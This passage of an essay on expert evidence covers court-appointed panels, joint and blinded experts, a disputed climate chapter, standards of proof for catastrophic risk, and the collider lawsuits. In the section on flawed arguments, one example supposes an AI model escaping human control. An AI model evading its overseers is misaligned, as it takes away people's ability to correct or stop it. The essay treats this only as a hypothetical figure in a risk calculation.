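The earlier round of questioning had revealed that Tugwell had dealings with implant makers on other subjects. He took $750 from Bristol-Myers Squibb for attending a three-hour meeting and raised $5,500 from that company and 3M for conferences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Refuses to Reject Report That Found Breast Implants Safe*. A close colleague, apparently the statistician who helped with Tugwell's part of the report, accepted at least $200,000 for work done for a Bristol-Myers subsidiary. Nobody had screened the statistician for conflicts. Tugwell had disclosed $5,000 of the conference money before his appointment but not the other $500. He had signed a form with instructions to report any new dealings to the selection panel, which had since disbanded.

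The women's lawyers asked Pointer to dismiss all four scientists and withdraw their report. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reports that a company spokeswoman denied the contact could have influenced the findings. Pointer refused. He had deliberately left the scientists free to deal with the companies on other matters, and he found Tugwell's work unbiased. He added that barring everyone with industry ties would exclude many of the academics best qualified to help.

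However, Pointer would not shield Tugwell from questions. Tugwell had written to him reserving the right to resign rather than discuss the allegations, but he answered everything he was asked on camera. Pointer described a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who criticise the research and not the researcher, and lawyers, who ask what might have influenced the researcher.

The payments probably did not decide the result. Hulka, who used much the same methods as Tugwell, reached the same conclusion, and so did independent panels that examined related questions. But the four scientists' agreement is weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be, because they had discussed the work and signed a joint summary.

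### What the panel cost and achieved

The panel took three years and cost about $940,000, most of it public money. The parties paid another $1.16 million or so for lawyers to represent the scientists. The total was about $78 for each of the 27,000 cases, a modest sum for an answer needed in all of them, but the worker with the damaged nerves could never afford to split such a bill with one manufacturer.

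Judge Robert Jones in Oregon did something similar in four months for $76,000. He appointed four "technical advisors", whom he had asked his first cousin, a respected biochemist, to find. He used a court's general powers instead of Rule 706, so that the parties would have no right to depose or cross-examine the advisers. When the women's lawyers complained, he gave both sides a short hearing with the advisers, limited to the scientific basis of their reports. Three of the advisers saw little support for the women's experts, while the fourth, an epidemiologist, thought that the women's epidemiologists had generally reasoned soundly. Jones excluded those epidemiologists anyway, on other grounds. He saved some of the time and money by limiting the parties' role, and several lawyers felt that they had known too little about the advisers and had too little chance to question them.

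Pointer's report had its main effect on settlements. He told Hooper and colleagues that claims for connective tissue and immune disease had lost their value and dropped out of negotiations. The report's influence is hard to isolate, because cases had been settling throughout, and by March 2001 nobody had finished editing the videos. The lawyers' opinions of the panel mostly followed their clients' interests. Hooper and colleagues describe the reports' quality as extraordinarily high, but advise judges to appoint such panels only in exceptional cases.

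### One expert for both sides

English civil courts more often ask the two sides to share an expert. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, grew out of a review by the judge Lord Woolf, who blamed party experts for much of the cost and delay of lawsuits. Parties need the court's permission to use any expert evidence. Every expert, even one hired by a single side, has a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the person paying. This duty gives an honest expert a reason to resist a lawyer's pressure, though reminders of such duties made no clear difference in Short's experiment. The duty also doesn't stop each side from choosing its own expert.

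A single joint expert removes that choice. If the parties cannot agree on an expert, the court may pick one from their lists. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and may ask written questions about the finished report. Both sides are liable for the fee. A judge can allow cross-examination, but most joint experts never face it.

Sharing an expert can save money. If a toxicologist charges £6,000, hiring one instead of two saves the parties £6,000 between them, but the saving disappears if each side also pays an adviser £3,000 to read the report and suggest questions. In 2001 the Lord Chancellor's Department, the ministry then responsible for the courts, judged that joint experts had worked well and made litigation less combative, though it was assessing its own reform.

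The main danger is that the outcome may depend on which school of thought the expert belongs to. Suppose toxicologists split 60 to 40 over whether low doses of the solvent damage nerves, and a hundred workers with identical injuries each get a joint expert at random. About sixty would get an expert from the majority school and forty would get one from the minority, and that could decide whether they win. A panel of three would not help much, since the majority school would hold most of the seats only 65 per cent of the time.

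If the profession splits 95 to 5, the joint expert will come from the majority in about 95 per cent of cases, and the majority will outnumber dissenters on a panel of three more than 99 per cent of the time. Joint experts therefore work best in a nearly unanimous profession, which is where opposing party experts mislead a jury most. When the profession is divided, party experts represent its views more accurately.

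In England, judges deciding whether to order a joint expert must consider whether there is likely to be a range of expert opinion. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a party that has seen the joint report may be allowed its own expert if its reasons for wanting one are not fanciful. A party that hires its own expert loses most of the savings from sharing one, and a judge has to decide whether the party has a scientific objection or merely dislikes the answer.

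### Opposing experts who testify together

Concurrent evidence lets the parties choose the experts but changes how the experts testify. Australian courts and tribunals developed the procedure, which lawyers call hot-tubbing, and English court rules have expressly provided for it since 2013. The details vary, but in the solvent case it would usually work as follows.

The two toxicologists exchange reports, then meet without the lawyers and sign a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. They might accept the same air measurements and the same study of factory workers, and disagree only about whether diabetes better explains this worker's symptoms. The judge and the lawyers turn the disputed points into an agenda. After the ordinary witnesses have finished, both toxicologists take the oath and sit side by side. On each point, the judge asks one for an opinion and invites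 the other to respond. The judge also asks questions, the experts may question each other directly, and the lawyers can still cross-examine. Before moving on, the judge usually asks whether either expert has anything to add.

Having the experts testify together makes evasion harder, because an answer that gets past a lawyer may not get past another toxicologist. The judge also hears both answers within minutes of each other instead of days apart. The joint statement may be just as valuable, because it spares her from hearing arguments about things nobody disputes. English courts can order a joint statement even when the experts will testify separately.

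Judges who have used the procedure tend to like it. Peter McClellan and Steven Rares, two of the Australian judges who did most to promote it, have argued that it shortens hearings and makes experts less partisan. The legal scholar Hazel Genn found that judges, lawyers and experts in an English pilot scheme in Manchester were largely positive, although few cases had gone through it. Judges can tell how long a hearing took, but they have much more trouble knowing whether the experts were less biased or just more polite, and they rarely learn whether they believed the right one.

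Experiments have so far done little to settle this. A good test would randomly assign experts to a side, as Murrie and Boccaccini's did, and tell only half of them that they would have to defend their opinions beside a colleague. Even if the result were favourable, the selection effect would remain, because two unusual experts are still unusual when they sit together. The judge would have to ask them how many of their colleagues share their views, and the joint statement is a good place to require an answer.

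The procedure also favors experts who are quick and confident in conversation, and it requires the judge to have read the reports closely enough to lead the discussion. Courts have used it mainly where a judge decides alone, so there is little experience of how a jury would respond.

### Experts who do not know their client

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed blinded experts in 2010. A lawyer tells an intermediary what kind of expert the case needs and supplies a file of the facts. The intermediary finds a qualified expert willing to testify for either side and passes on the file without naming the client. The expert writes a report and learns who asked for it only if the lawyer decides to use it, by which time the main opinion is fixed in writing. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, which adapts Robertson's research for lawyers, explains that neither the other side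 nor the court has to consent or even know.

A dispute about asbestos shows the kind of bias he hoped to remove. Robertson and Yokum cite research comparing two groups of radiologists who looked for signs of lung damage. Those working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9 per cent of the time, while the second group found them 4.5 per cent of the time. The second group called itself independent, but defence lawyers had commissioned its work, so the true rate may lie anywhere between those figures.

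In their 2012 experiment, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. Some jurors learned that the patient's expert was blinded, some that the doctor's was, and some saw two ordinary experts. With two ordinary experts, 46 per cent of jurors found the doctor negligent. Blinding the patient's expert doubled the odds of that finding, and blinding the doctor's expert halved them. From 46 per cent, that is a rise to about 63 per cent or a fall to about 30. Blinding also changed the average damages award by more than $100,000.

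These effects are large, but they don't show that jurors decide better when they trust blinded experts. The staged trial included negligent care, so a blinded expert for the doctor led jurors away from the right answer. In the terms used for mock juries, blinding increased belief, with no sign that it increased sensitivity. Jurors' trust is justified only if blinded experts are right more often. The experiment could not test that, because the researchers chose at random which expert to describe as blinded.

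There is good reason to think they would be right more often, provided that lawyers cannot keep trying. Assume that a blinded expert reaches the correct conclusion 80 per cent of the time. A favourable opinion is then four times as likely if the client's claim is true as if it is false, since 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the lawyer may secretly consult up to three such experts and present one who agrees with her, the ratio falls to about 2:

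(1 − 0.2³) ÷ (1 − 0.8³) = 0.992 ÷ 0.488 ≈ 2

With ten attempts it is about 1.1, and the opinion is nearly worthless as evidence. The Civil Jury Project's version therefore allows each lawyer one blinded expert per case, and the intermediary swears to the court that it consulted only one. This safeguard depends on the intermediary being trustworthy, and a lawyer with enough money might find a second intermediary.

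A lawyer who dislikes the blinded opinion can withhold it and hire an unblinded expert, and her opponent will usually not find out. She also chooses the records the blinded expert sees, so a one-sided selection could bias an expert who does not know which side it favours. The opposing side can challenge the selection in cross-examination, but only if it knows what she left out.

Most of the evidence comes from people who favour the method. Robertson ran the main experiment on his own proposal, and the Civil Jury Project promises lawyers that a blinded expert is worth about $175,000 to their client in a half-million-dollar case. Later work is more mixed. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) reports that blinding made experts more credible when mock jurors deliberated, although other facts and the jurors' values still mattered a great deal. In a mock criminal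 trial, a blinded expert helped the defence but did not have a similar effect for the prosecution.

### Whether neutrality hides a choice of viewpoint

The most serious objection to neutral experts is that someone has to choose them, and the choice may settle the dispute before anyone testifies. An expert can have no financial interest in a case and still belong to a school of thought. Pointer's panel had no pathologist and finished its report without help from a chemist who understood silicone, which some of the women's lawyers considered a fatal gap. Another lawyer complained that a panel reviewing published research could say nothing about individual women who fell ill after receiving implants and recovered when surgeons removed them. An epidemiologist would reply that such cases cannot show cause without a comparison group. That may be correct, but it reflects the standards of one field,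 and the court gave those standards more influence by choosing to consult an epidemiologist.

Supporters of neutral experts reply that the parties can still cross-examine them and call experts of their own. Rule 706 guarantees both, and Tugwell's eventual testimony shows that the guarantee has some practical effect. But the protection is weaker than it sounds. A lawyer can easily ask about payments, but an assumption that most of a profession shares is hard to expose without an expert from outside it. Jurors may also give the court's expert the benefit of the doubt that they deny to the parties' experts. In England, a single joint expert might never be cross-examined.

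Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement is probably more helpful. To answer it, neutral experts must describe the range of opinion in their field as well as their own place in it, and the parties can check whether that description is accurate. The panel's answer would have been worth less if only its members had judged which dissenters were responsible, so the parties' own experts remain useful even when the court has appointed one.

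### The climate chapter in the judges' manual

Judges can also get neutral help from a book, which lawyers cannot cross-examine. The Federal Judicial Center has published the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* since 1994, more recently with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025, with new chapters including ones on artificial intelligence and climate science. According to ProPublica's *Under GOP Pressure, Federal Agency Pulls Climate Change Chapter From Official Manual* (2026), the climate chapter ran to more than 90 pages and generally followed the conclusions of the United Nations' climate panel, while noting uncertainty in some areas. It also covered methods for tracing particular weather events to warming and its causes, which are disputed in lawsuits against oil companies.

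On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded the withdrawal of the climate chapter. A group of them also wrote to Congress, calling the manual an "inappropriate attempt to rig case outcomes in favor of one side". On 6 February the Center's director, Judge Robin Rosenberg, replied in a single sentence that the Center had omitted the chapter, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports. The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website until 7 August, when they took it down for an independent review after President Trump had called their climate guidance "biased" and "fraudulent", according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual* (2026). They said the review concerned how they had produced the chapter, not whether climate science is valid.

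The critics' best argument concerns the chapter's origins. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote it, have ties to Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and they thanked its executive director, Michael Burger, for his help. *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026), a forensic accountant's opinion article in the National Law Review, says that Burger is also counsel to a law firm suing oil companies, that the chapter did not disclose this, and that one of the peer reviewers had testified as an expert for plaintiffs in climate cases. Pielke's *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* alleges that an unacknowledged author wrote part of the chapter.

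Wentz and Horton answer that scientists and judges reviewed the chapter as rigorously as any other. That answers the charge that the chapter is wrong better than it answers the charge of undisclosed interests. If the account of Burger's work is right, neither would likely have passed the screening for Pointer's panel, which treated close ties to a party's associates as a conflict. Such strict rules would exclude many people who know the subject well, while disclosure would have excluded nobody.

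The attorneys general also complained that the authors had ignored scientists who disagree, including those who wrote a 2025 report for the Department of Energy. Other scientists have criticised that report extensively, and a judge ruled in January that the department had broken the law in issuing it. David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that a chapter on the measles vaccine would not have to include its opponents (*Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*, 2026). His comparison works for the basic finding that emissions warm the planet, on which climate scientists overwhelmingly agree, but less well for the question of how much of a particular flood's damage a particular company caused. Research on that question is newer and the courts are still hearing the argument, so a neutral chapter should set out the disagreements.

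Twenty-eight other contributors to the manual objected that without the climate chapter, judges would have nothing to set against "adversarially hired and paid witnesses", according to *Political Attack Scientists Condemn Removal of Climate Chapter From US Judges Reference*. The Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter without giving a finding of error, and other subjects may be vulnerable to the same pressure. In September a guest article on Watts Up With That?, a site that disputes mainstream climate science, called for the manual's general chapter on how science works to be removed as well (*Manual for judges saying “How Science Works” is very wrong on climate*, 2026).

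A manual can also influence a case without the parties' knowledge. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge who wants the chapter restored, told Eos that she used to read the manual to supplement what the lawyers told her, and sometimes to replace it. Lawyers cannot respond to a passage if they don't know the judge relied on it. Judges could reduce this problem by telling both sides which parts of the manual they plan to use and letting them respond, much as Pointer's scientists had to answer questions about their report.

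## Standards of proof when the alleged harm is catastrophic

Even an expert whom everyone trusts can only say how likely a harm is. Someone still has to decide how likely it must be before a court awards damages or a government restricts a product. That threshold is the standard of proof, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How likely is likely enough

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, for example that a product is dangerous. If the claim is false, acting on it is worse than not acting by an amount C. If the claim is true, failing to act is worse than acting by an amount L.

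Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Failing to act is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. She should act when the first is smaller:

(1 − p)C < pL

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), and dividing by C + L gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

In the solvent case, the manufacturer loses $100,000 if the court wrongly finds against it, and the worker loses the same sum if the court wrongly finds for the manufacturer. C therefore equals L, and the threshold is 50 per cent, the civil standard. Criminal courts regard convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times worse, C is 10L and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The threshold drops below 50 per cent when failing to act is the worse mistake. If L is 9C, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if L is 99C, it is 1 per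 cent.

Each action has its own threshold because each has its own costs. Suppose an accident with an AI system would do $100 billion of damage. A testing rule would cost $0.2 billion and prevent a fifth of the damage, so L is $20 billion minus the rule's cost, or $19.8 billion. The rule is worth having if the chance of an accident is above 1 per cent. A ban that cost $30 billion and prevented all the damage would have an L of $70 billion and a threshold of 30 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent can consistently support the rule and oppose the ban.

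### Objections to a low threshold

People disagree about L at least as much as about p. One legislator may count only the people alive today, while another also counts everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, which could make L a thousand times larger. If the first legislator's threshold is 1 per cent, the second's is about 0.001 per cent. They could agree that the risk is 0.1 per cent and still vote in opposite ways. An expert on neural networks has no special authority on how much unborn generations should count, so a witness who testifies that the danger "justifies" a ban is answering a question that belongs to the legislature.

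Large enough stakes also seem to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. If L is 8 billion lives and the burden of a precaution is equivalent to one life, the threshold probability is about one in 8 billion. Hardly anyone could be that certain a particular warning was false.

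*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to treat warnings of disaster, argues that the objection to acting on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are much higher. It adds that risk managers often have to work with disputed probabilities based on experts' judgement. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to draw on.

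The reply refutes the view that the case for caution must rest on a tiny probability. But someone can claim a large probability without having used any method to estimate it, as Russell's deposition showed. If governments acted on every large number, people who wanted action would have a reason to supply one. The decision-maker still has to ask what evidence supports p.

Delaying AI may also do great harm. If AI speeds up medical research, some patients who would have lived will die because of a delay. Suppose a year's delay causes 100,000 such deaths, and a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. If the delay were certain to prevent the catastrophe, the threshold would be about 1 in 80,000. If it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it, L would fall to 8 million lives and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 80. If less careful developers used the year to catch up, the delay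 could make a catastrophe more likely, in which case no value of p would justify it.

### Leaded petrol and benzene

American courts faced a similar problem when agencies regulated substances before anyone could prove how harmful they were. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed it to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, and one said harm must at least be probable.

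The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Under the threshold formula, the required probability is also nearly inversely proportional to L when L is much larger than C. Doubling L from 99C to 198C lowers the threshold from 1 per cent to just over 0.5 per cent.

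Wright explained why the EPA could not have produced firmer proof. Everybody breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint, and the damage might take a lifetime to appear. Researchers could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses. The court therefore did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The EPA could rely on trends, incomplete data and theoretical projections if it gave rational reasons for its conclusion, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

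The EPA had also chosen a fairly mild measure, reducing lead in steps over five years instead of banning it. To ban lead, the Act would have required the EPA to find that the likely replacement was less dangerous. Advocates of delaying AI need to make the same check, because less careful developers might catch up.

The judges in *Ethyl* deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean, so an agency could rely less on that part of *Ethyl* today.

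Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court ruled against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which had acted on less evidence when it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA's policy was to presume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless there is clear proof of a safe level, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

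In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to find that benzene posed a significant health risk in the workplace before setting a new limit. He called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best", and noted that OSHA had not asked for comments on whether that level was dangerous, and that under its policy the answer made no difference. Yet the new limit would have cost one branch of the oil industry about $82,000 for each of the 300 workers it protected.

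Stevens left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court took up that question the next year and upheld limits on cotton dust that OSHA had set without weighing the two.

*Ethyl* and the benzene decision are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because the EPA had found "a significant risk of harm" and explained why, while OSHA had presumed a risk. The benzene decision also did not establish that 10 parts per million was safe. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 part per million limit again, this time after estimating the risk at low exposures.

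Neither decision controls what a government may do about AI, because each interprets a particular statute. But a legislature writing an AI law would have to choose, as Congress did in the Clean Air Act, how much evidence to require for each kind of action. Congress allowed the EPA to regulate fuel additives on evidence of danger, but required evidence of an actual "adverse effect" before the agency could start the much more disruptive process of setting national air standards. An AI law could similarly require little evidence before a regulator orders a developer to test a model, and much more before it bans one. If the law also required a finding of significant risk, the regulator would have to support that finding with tests, incidents or a causal argument, and could not presume that every powerful model might cause a catastrophe.

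### Acetaminophen in court and in government

A claim can fail in court and still deserve a regulator's attention, because a judge who excludes an expert has not found the expert's opinion false. Suppose judges exclude 60 per cent of experts whose claims are false and 40 per cent of those whose claims are true. A regulator who gave a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 7 per cent after an exclusion. If her threshold for acting is 1 per cent, she should still act. The exclusion of Russell's fourth opinion should lower her estimate even less, because the judge was partly worried about distracting the jury.

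A court and a government have treated the same expert's work differently in the dispute over whether acetaminophen in pregnancy causes autism and ADHD. In 2023 Judge Denise Cote excluded the families' five experts, including Andrea Baccarelli. According to Legal Newsline's *Tylenol-causes-autism lawsuits revived by Second Circuit*, she wrote that their analyses served to "obfuscate the weakness of the evidence", and complained that none of Baccarelli's studies recorded how much of the drug the women had taken. She later excluded a sixth expert, partly because the expert had not properly accounted for genetics. Autism and ADHD often run in families, so a study can mistake an inherited condition for an effect of the drug.

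The families appealed. In August 2025 their lawyer told the appeals court that one of the excluded experts had co-written a new study linking the drug to the conditions, as Mealey's *Court Told Excluded Expert Penned Study Linking Acetaminophen With Autism/ADHD* (2025) reports. The next month President Trump and senior health officials publicly suggested that the drug was linked to autism, and a White House press release quoted Baccarelli. The families' lawyers then sent the government's statements to the appeals court.

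Critics objected to the government's reliance on Baccarelli. ACSH, an advocacy group, complained in *The Jello Theory of Disease and the Tylenol-Autism Litigation* that Cote had already "eviscerated" Baccarelli's opinion in a 148-page ruling. Reed Smith wrote on its product liability blog, in *there is no established causation between acetaminophen and autism*, that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself did not claim to have established causation.

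Officials were entitled to consider Baccarelli's work, because a health agency may have good reason to warn about a danger that is less likely than not to be real. But Cote's objections about doses and genes are reasons to lower the estimated probability of harm, and a health agency has to answer them just as a court does. A warning can also do harm. Scientists who objected to the 2021 "Consensus Statement" feared that women would avoid acetaminophen or turn to less safe drugs, and untreated pain and fever can harm both the woman and the fetus.

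The right threshold therefore depends on the advice given in the warning. Suppose that failing to warn of a real danger would do 20 units of harm. If the danger is not real, advising people to take the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, as in the 2021 statement, might do 1 unit of harm, which gives a threshold of about 5 per cent. Advising them never to take the drug might do 10 units, which raises the threshold to 33 per cent.

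If an agency would issue a warning at a 5 per cent chance that the drug causes autism, its warning is poor evidence that the drug probably does, which is what the families must prove.

When the Second Circuit reinstated Baccarelli and two other experts in July 2026, it said it was not deciding how policymakers should regulate Tylenol. The Daily Record's *Appeals court revives hundreds of private lawsuits linking Tylenol to autism* (2026), a Reuters report, says there is no firm scientific evidence of a link between the drug and autism. But the court noted that numerous relevant studies had appeared since the experts were excluded, according to JURIST's *US appeals court reverses dismissal of Tylenol cases* (2026). Legal Newsline's *Full 2nd Circuit will be asked to revisit Tylenol-autism case* reports that the FDA was still investigating in July.

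In July the Second Circuit sent the Tylenol autism lawsuits back to Judge Cote. On 16 October it refused to reconsider that ruling (Varona 2026, *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*). Kenvue plans to appeal to the Supreme Court (Novak Jones, *Kenvue voit sa demande de réexamen rejetée après la réouverture des procès*) and has said it will again try to show that the experts are unreliable.

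### The chance that the expert's argument is wrong

The p in the threshold formula is the decision-maker's own probability, which may differ greatly from the expert's figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the probability of disaster if her argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, A the event that her argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. The vertical bar means "given that":

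P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a billion to the reader's estimate, and the possibility that it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

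The increase depends heavily on the last of these guesses. If the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is only one in a million even when the argument is flawed, the total is about two in a billion. A flaw in a proof of safety does not show that the activity is dangerous, so a decision-maker has to ask how dangerous the activity would look without the expert's argument, as well as how likely the argument is to fail.

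Mistakes in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another study they cite found errors in about 11 per cent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the odds of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in his reasoning was surely far larger.

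Ord and colleagues look for errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. An engineer estimating the danger of a gas leak might misunderstand how the gas burns, leave the wind out of her model, or mix up feet and metres. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of being adequate when the parts it depends on are adequate, the whole argument has about a 97 per cent chance of being adequate. A second argument helps most when it is independent of the first, because two arguments that rely on the same mistaken theory will both fail.

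An AI developer's assurance needs the same treatment. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping human control. A regulator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the tests behind this figure missed something important, and that if they did, the chance of escape is 1 per cent. She should then estimate the risk at about 1 in 5,000, about 200 times the developer's figure.

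Warnings can be flawed too. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one, though they concentrate on low ones. Imagine an expert who argues that AI has a 90 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Her argument relies on seven claims, and a legislator thinks each is 80 per cent likely to be true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all seven are true is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. If the legislator would put the risk at 1 per cent without this argument, her estimate is:

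0.9 × 0.21 + 0.01 × 0.79 ≈ 0.20

Allowing for error reduces the expert's 90 per cent to 20 per cent. This reduction would change the legislator's vote on a ban with a threshold of 30 per cent, but not on a testing rule with a threshold of 1 per cent.

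## Catastrophe claims heard in courts, agencies and citizen panels before AI

Since the 1970s, critics of nuclear power, genetic engineering and particle physics have warned that accidents could kill large numbers of people or destroy the planet. Courts, government agencies and, in one American city, a group of residents had to decide how to respond. They had trouble finding neutral advice, because most people who understood these fields worked in them.

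### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

The European physics laboratory CERN smashes protons together in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), under the border between France and Switzerland. Some theories implied that these collisions could create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but a few critics feared that one might survive and swallow the Earth.

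In March 2008, before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it. They had no lawyers. They relied on an American statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and argued that the United States should have done so before helping to pay for the collider.

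In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* because American involvement was too slight for the statute to apply. She did not ridicule the claim, writing, "This extremely complex debate is of concern to more than just the physicists."

Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, supported the government in a brief summarised by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009). They called the danger speculative and pointed out that the United States supplied only 10 per cent of the money, so withdrawing it would not halt the project.

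The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that Wagner could not sue. A plaintiff in a federal court needs "standing", which means a credible threat of injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm is not enough. They added that the US government had no control over the collider, and that Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. By then the LHC was running at half its full energy, according to Zyga (2010), *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*.

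Requiring plaintiffs to show a credible threat comes close to making them prove the science before the court has heard the evidence. But the court's other reasons were sufficient, since an order to the Department of Energy would not have stopped a machine in Europe. Plaintiffs in Europe also failed. The law professor Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that a Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to intervene, without giving reasons.

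### Johnson's test for a field with no neutral experts

Johnson asked what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. The main safety argument in 2008 came from the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Cosmic rays have long been striking dense old stars called white dwarfs. If energetic collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars should no longer exist, yet astronomers can still see them. Johnson writes that almost every possible witness feared for either his livelihood or his life. He points out that Mangano worked for CERN, that Giddings had the prospect of a visiting position there, and that CERN's own people had reviewed their work. A physicist who spoke against the collider might lose colleagues' respect or a chance of promotion.

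The Daubert factors would be little help. The only conclusive test of the critics' theory would destroy the planet. General acceptance favoured CERN, but the physicists who accepted the safety argument were the people whose judgement the plaintiffs were challenging.

Johnson also doubts that a judge could simply weigh costs and benefits. Richard Posner, a federal judge and economist, had tried this for an older collider on Long Island. He assumed $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and a one-in-a-million chance, over ten years, of an extinction that he priced at $500 trillion:

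$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

Johnson turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion by changing the benefits to $3 billion and the price of extinction to $180 trillion, figures he considered just as reasonable. Posner admitted that his estimate of the yearly benefits was arbitrary.

So Johnson proposes that judges examine the scientists and how they worked, which lay people can understand better than the physics. He would have a judge consider four possible sources of error:

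- The theory may be wrong, which is more likely if it is new and still changing.
- The work may contain mistakes in its data, calculations or assumptions.
- Honest scientists may have deceived themselves, for example because everyone around them wanted the same answer.
- Scientists may have shaded their conclusions to protect their careers or their project.

Johnson found that physicists had changed their theoretical reasons for confidence. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might. Physicists then relied on the argument that any such black hole would evaporate, until a leading expert on evaporation questioned it in 2004. CERN eventually stopped basing its safety case on that argument. Johnson also notes, as a possible source of error, that the argument from white dwarfs depended on eight stars, and that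 Giddings and Mangano cited a single paper for five of them.

His best evidence of bias comes from the Long Island collider. Four physicists, three of whom planned to run experiments there, reported that on one set of assumptions the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 5,000, which they called a "comfortable margin". After the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticised their reasoning, they lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their opinion about what risk was acceptable.

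Judges could use subpoenas and depositions to find out whether physicists had kept doubts to themselves. Johnson thinks the answers might justify halting the Large Hadron Collider until a full trial, even if the judge could not tell who was right about black holes. He cites *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), in which an appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop a mine from weakening the mountainside above its track. The experts were evenly split, but the court said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

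Johnson admits that his scepticism could go too far. If a judge can distrust scientists merely because scientists have been wrong before, anyone could stop any experiment that lay people do not understand. He tries to prevent this by asking for specific signs of weakness, but those signs may be common in safe projects too. If 90 per cent of safe experiments and 95 per cent of dangerous ones showed signs of groupthink, for example, finding such signs would raise a one-in-a-million risk to only about 1.06 in a million. A judge who discounts the physicists' assurance still needs her own estimate of the danger, and Johnson offers no way to reach one.

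The changing arguments also look less damaging on closer inspection. In their 2008 argument, physicists provisionally granted their critics' main premises, that black holes would form and would not evaporate, and still found no danger. The figure of 1 in 5,000 was an upper limit under pessimistic assumptions, although Johnson treats it as a risk the authors were willing to take.

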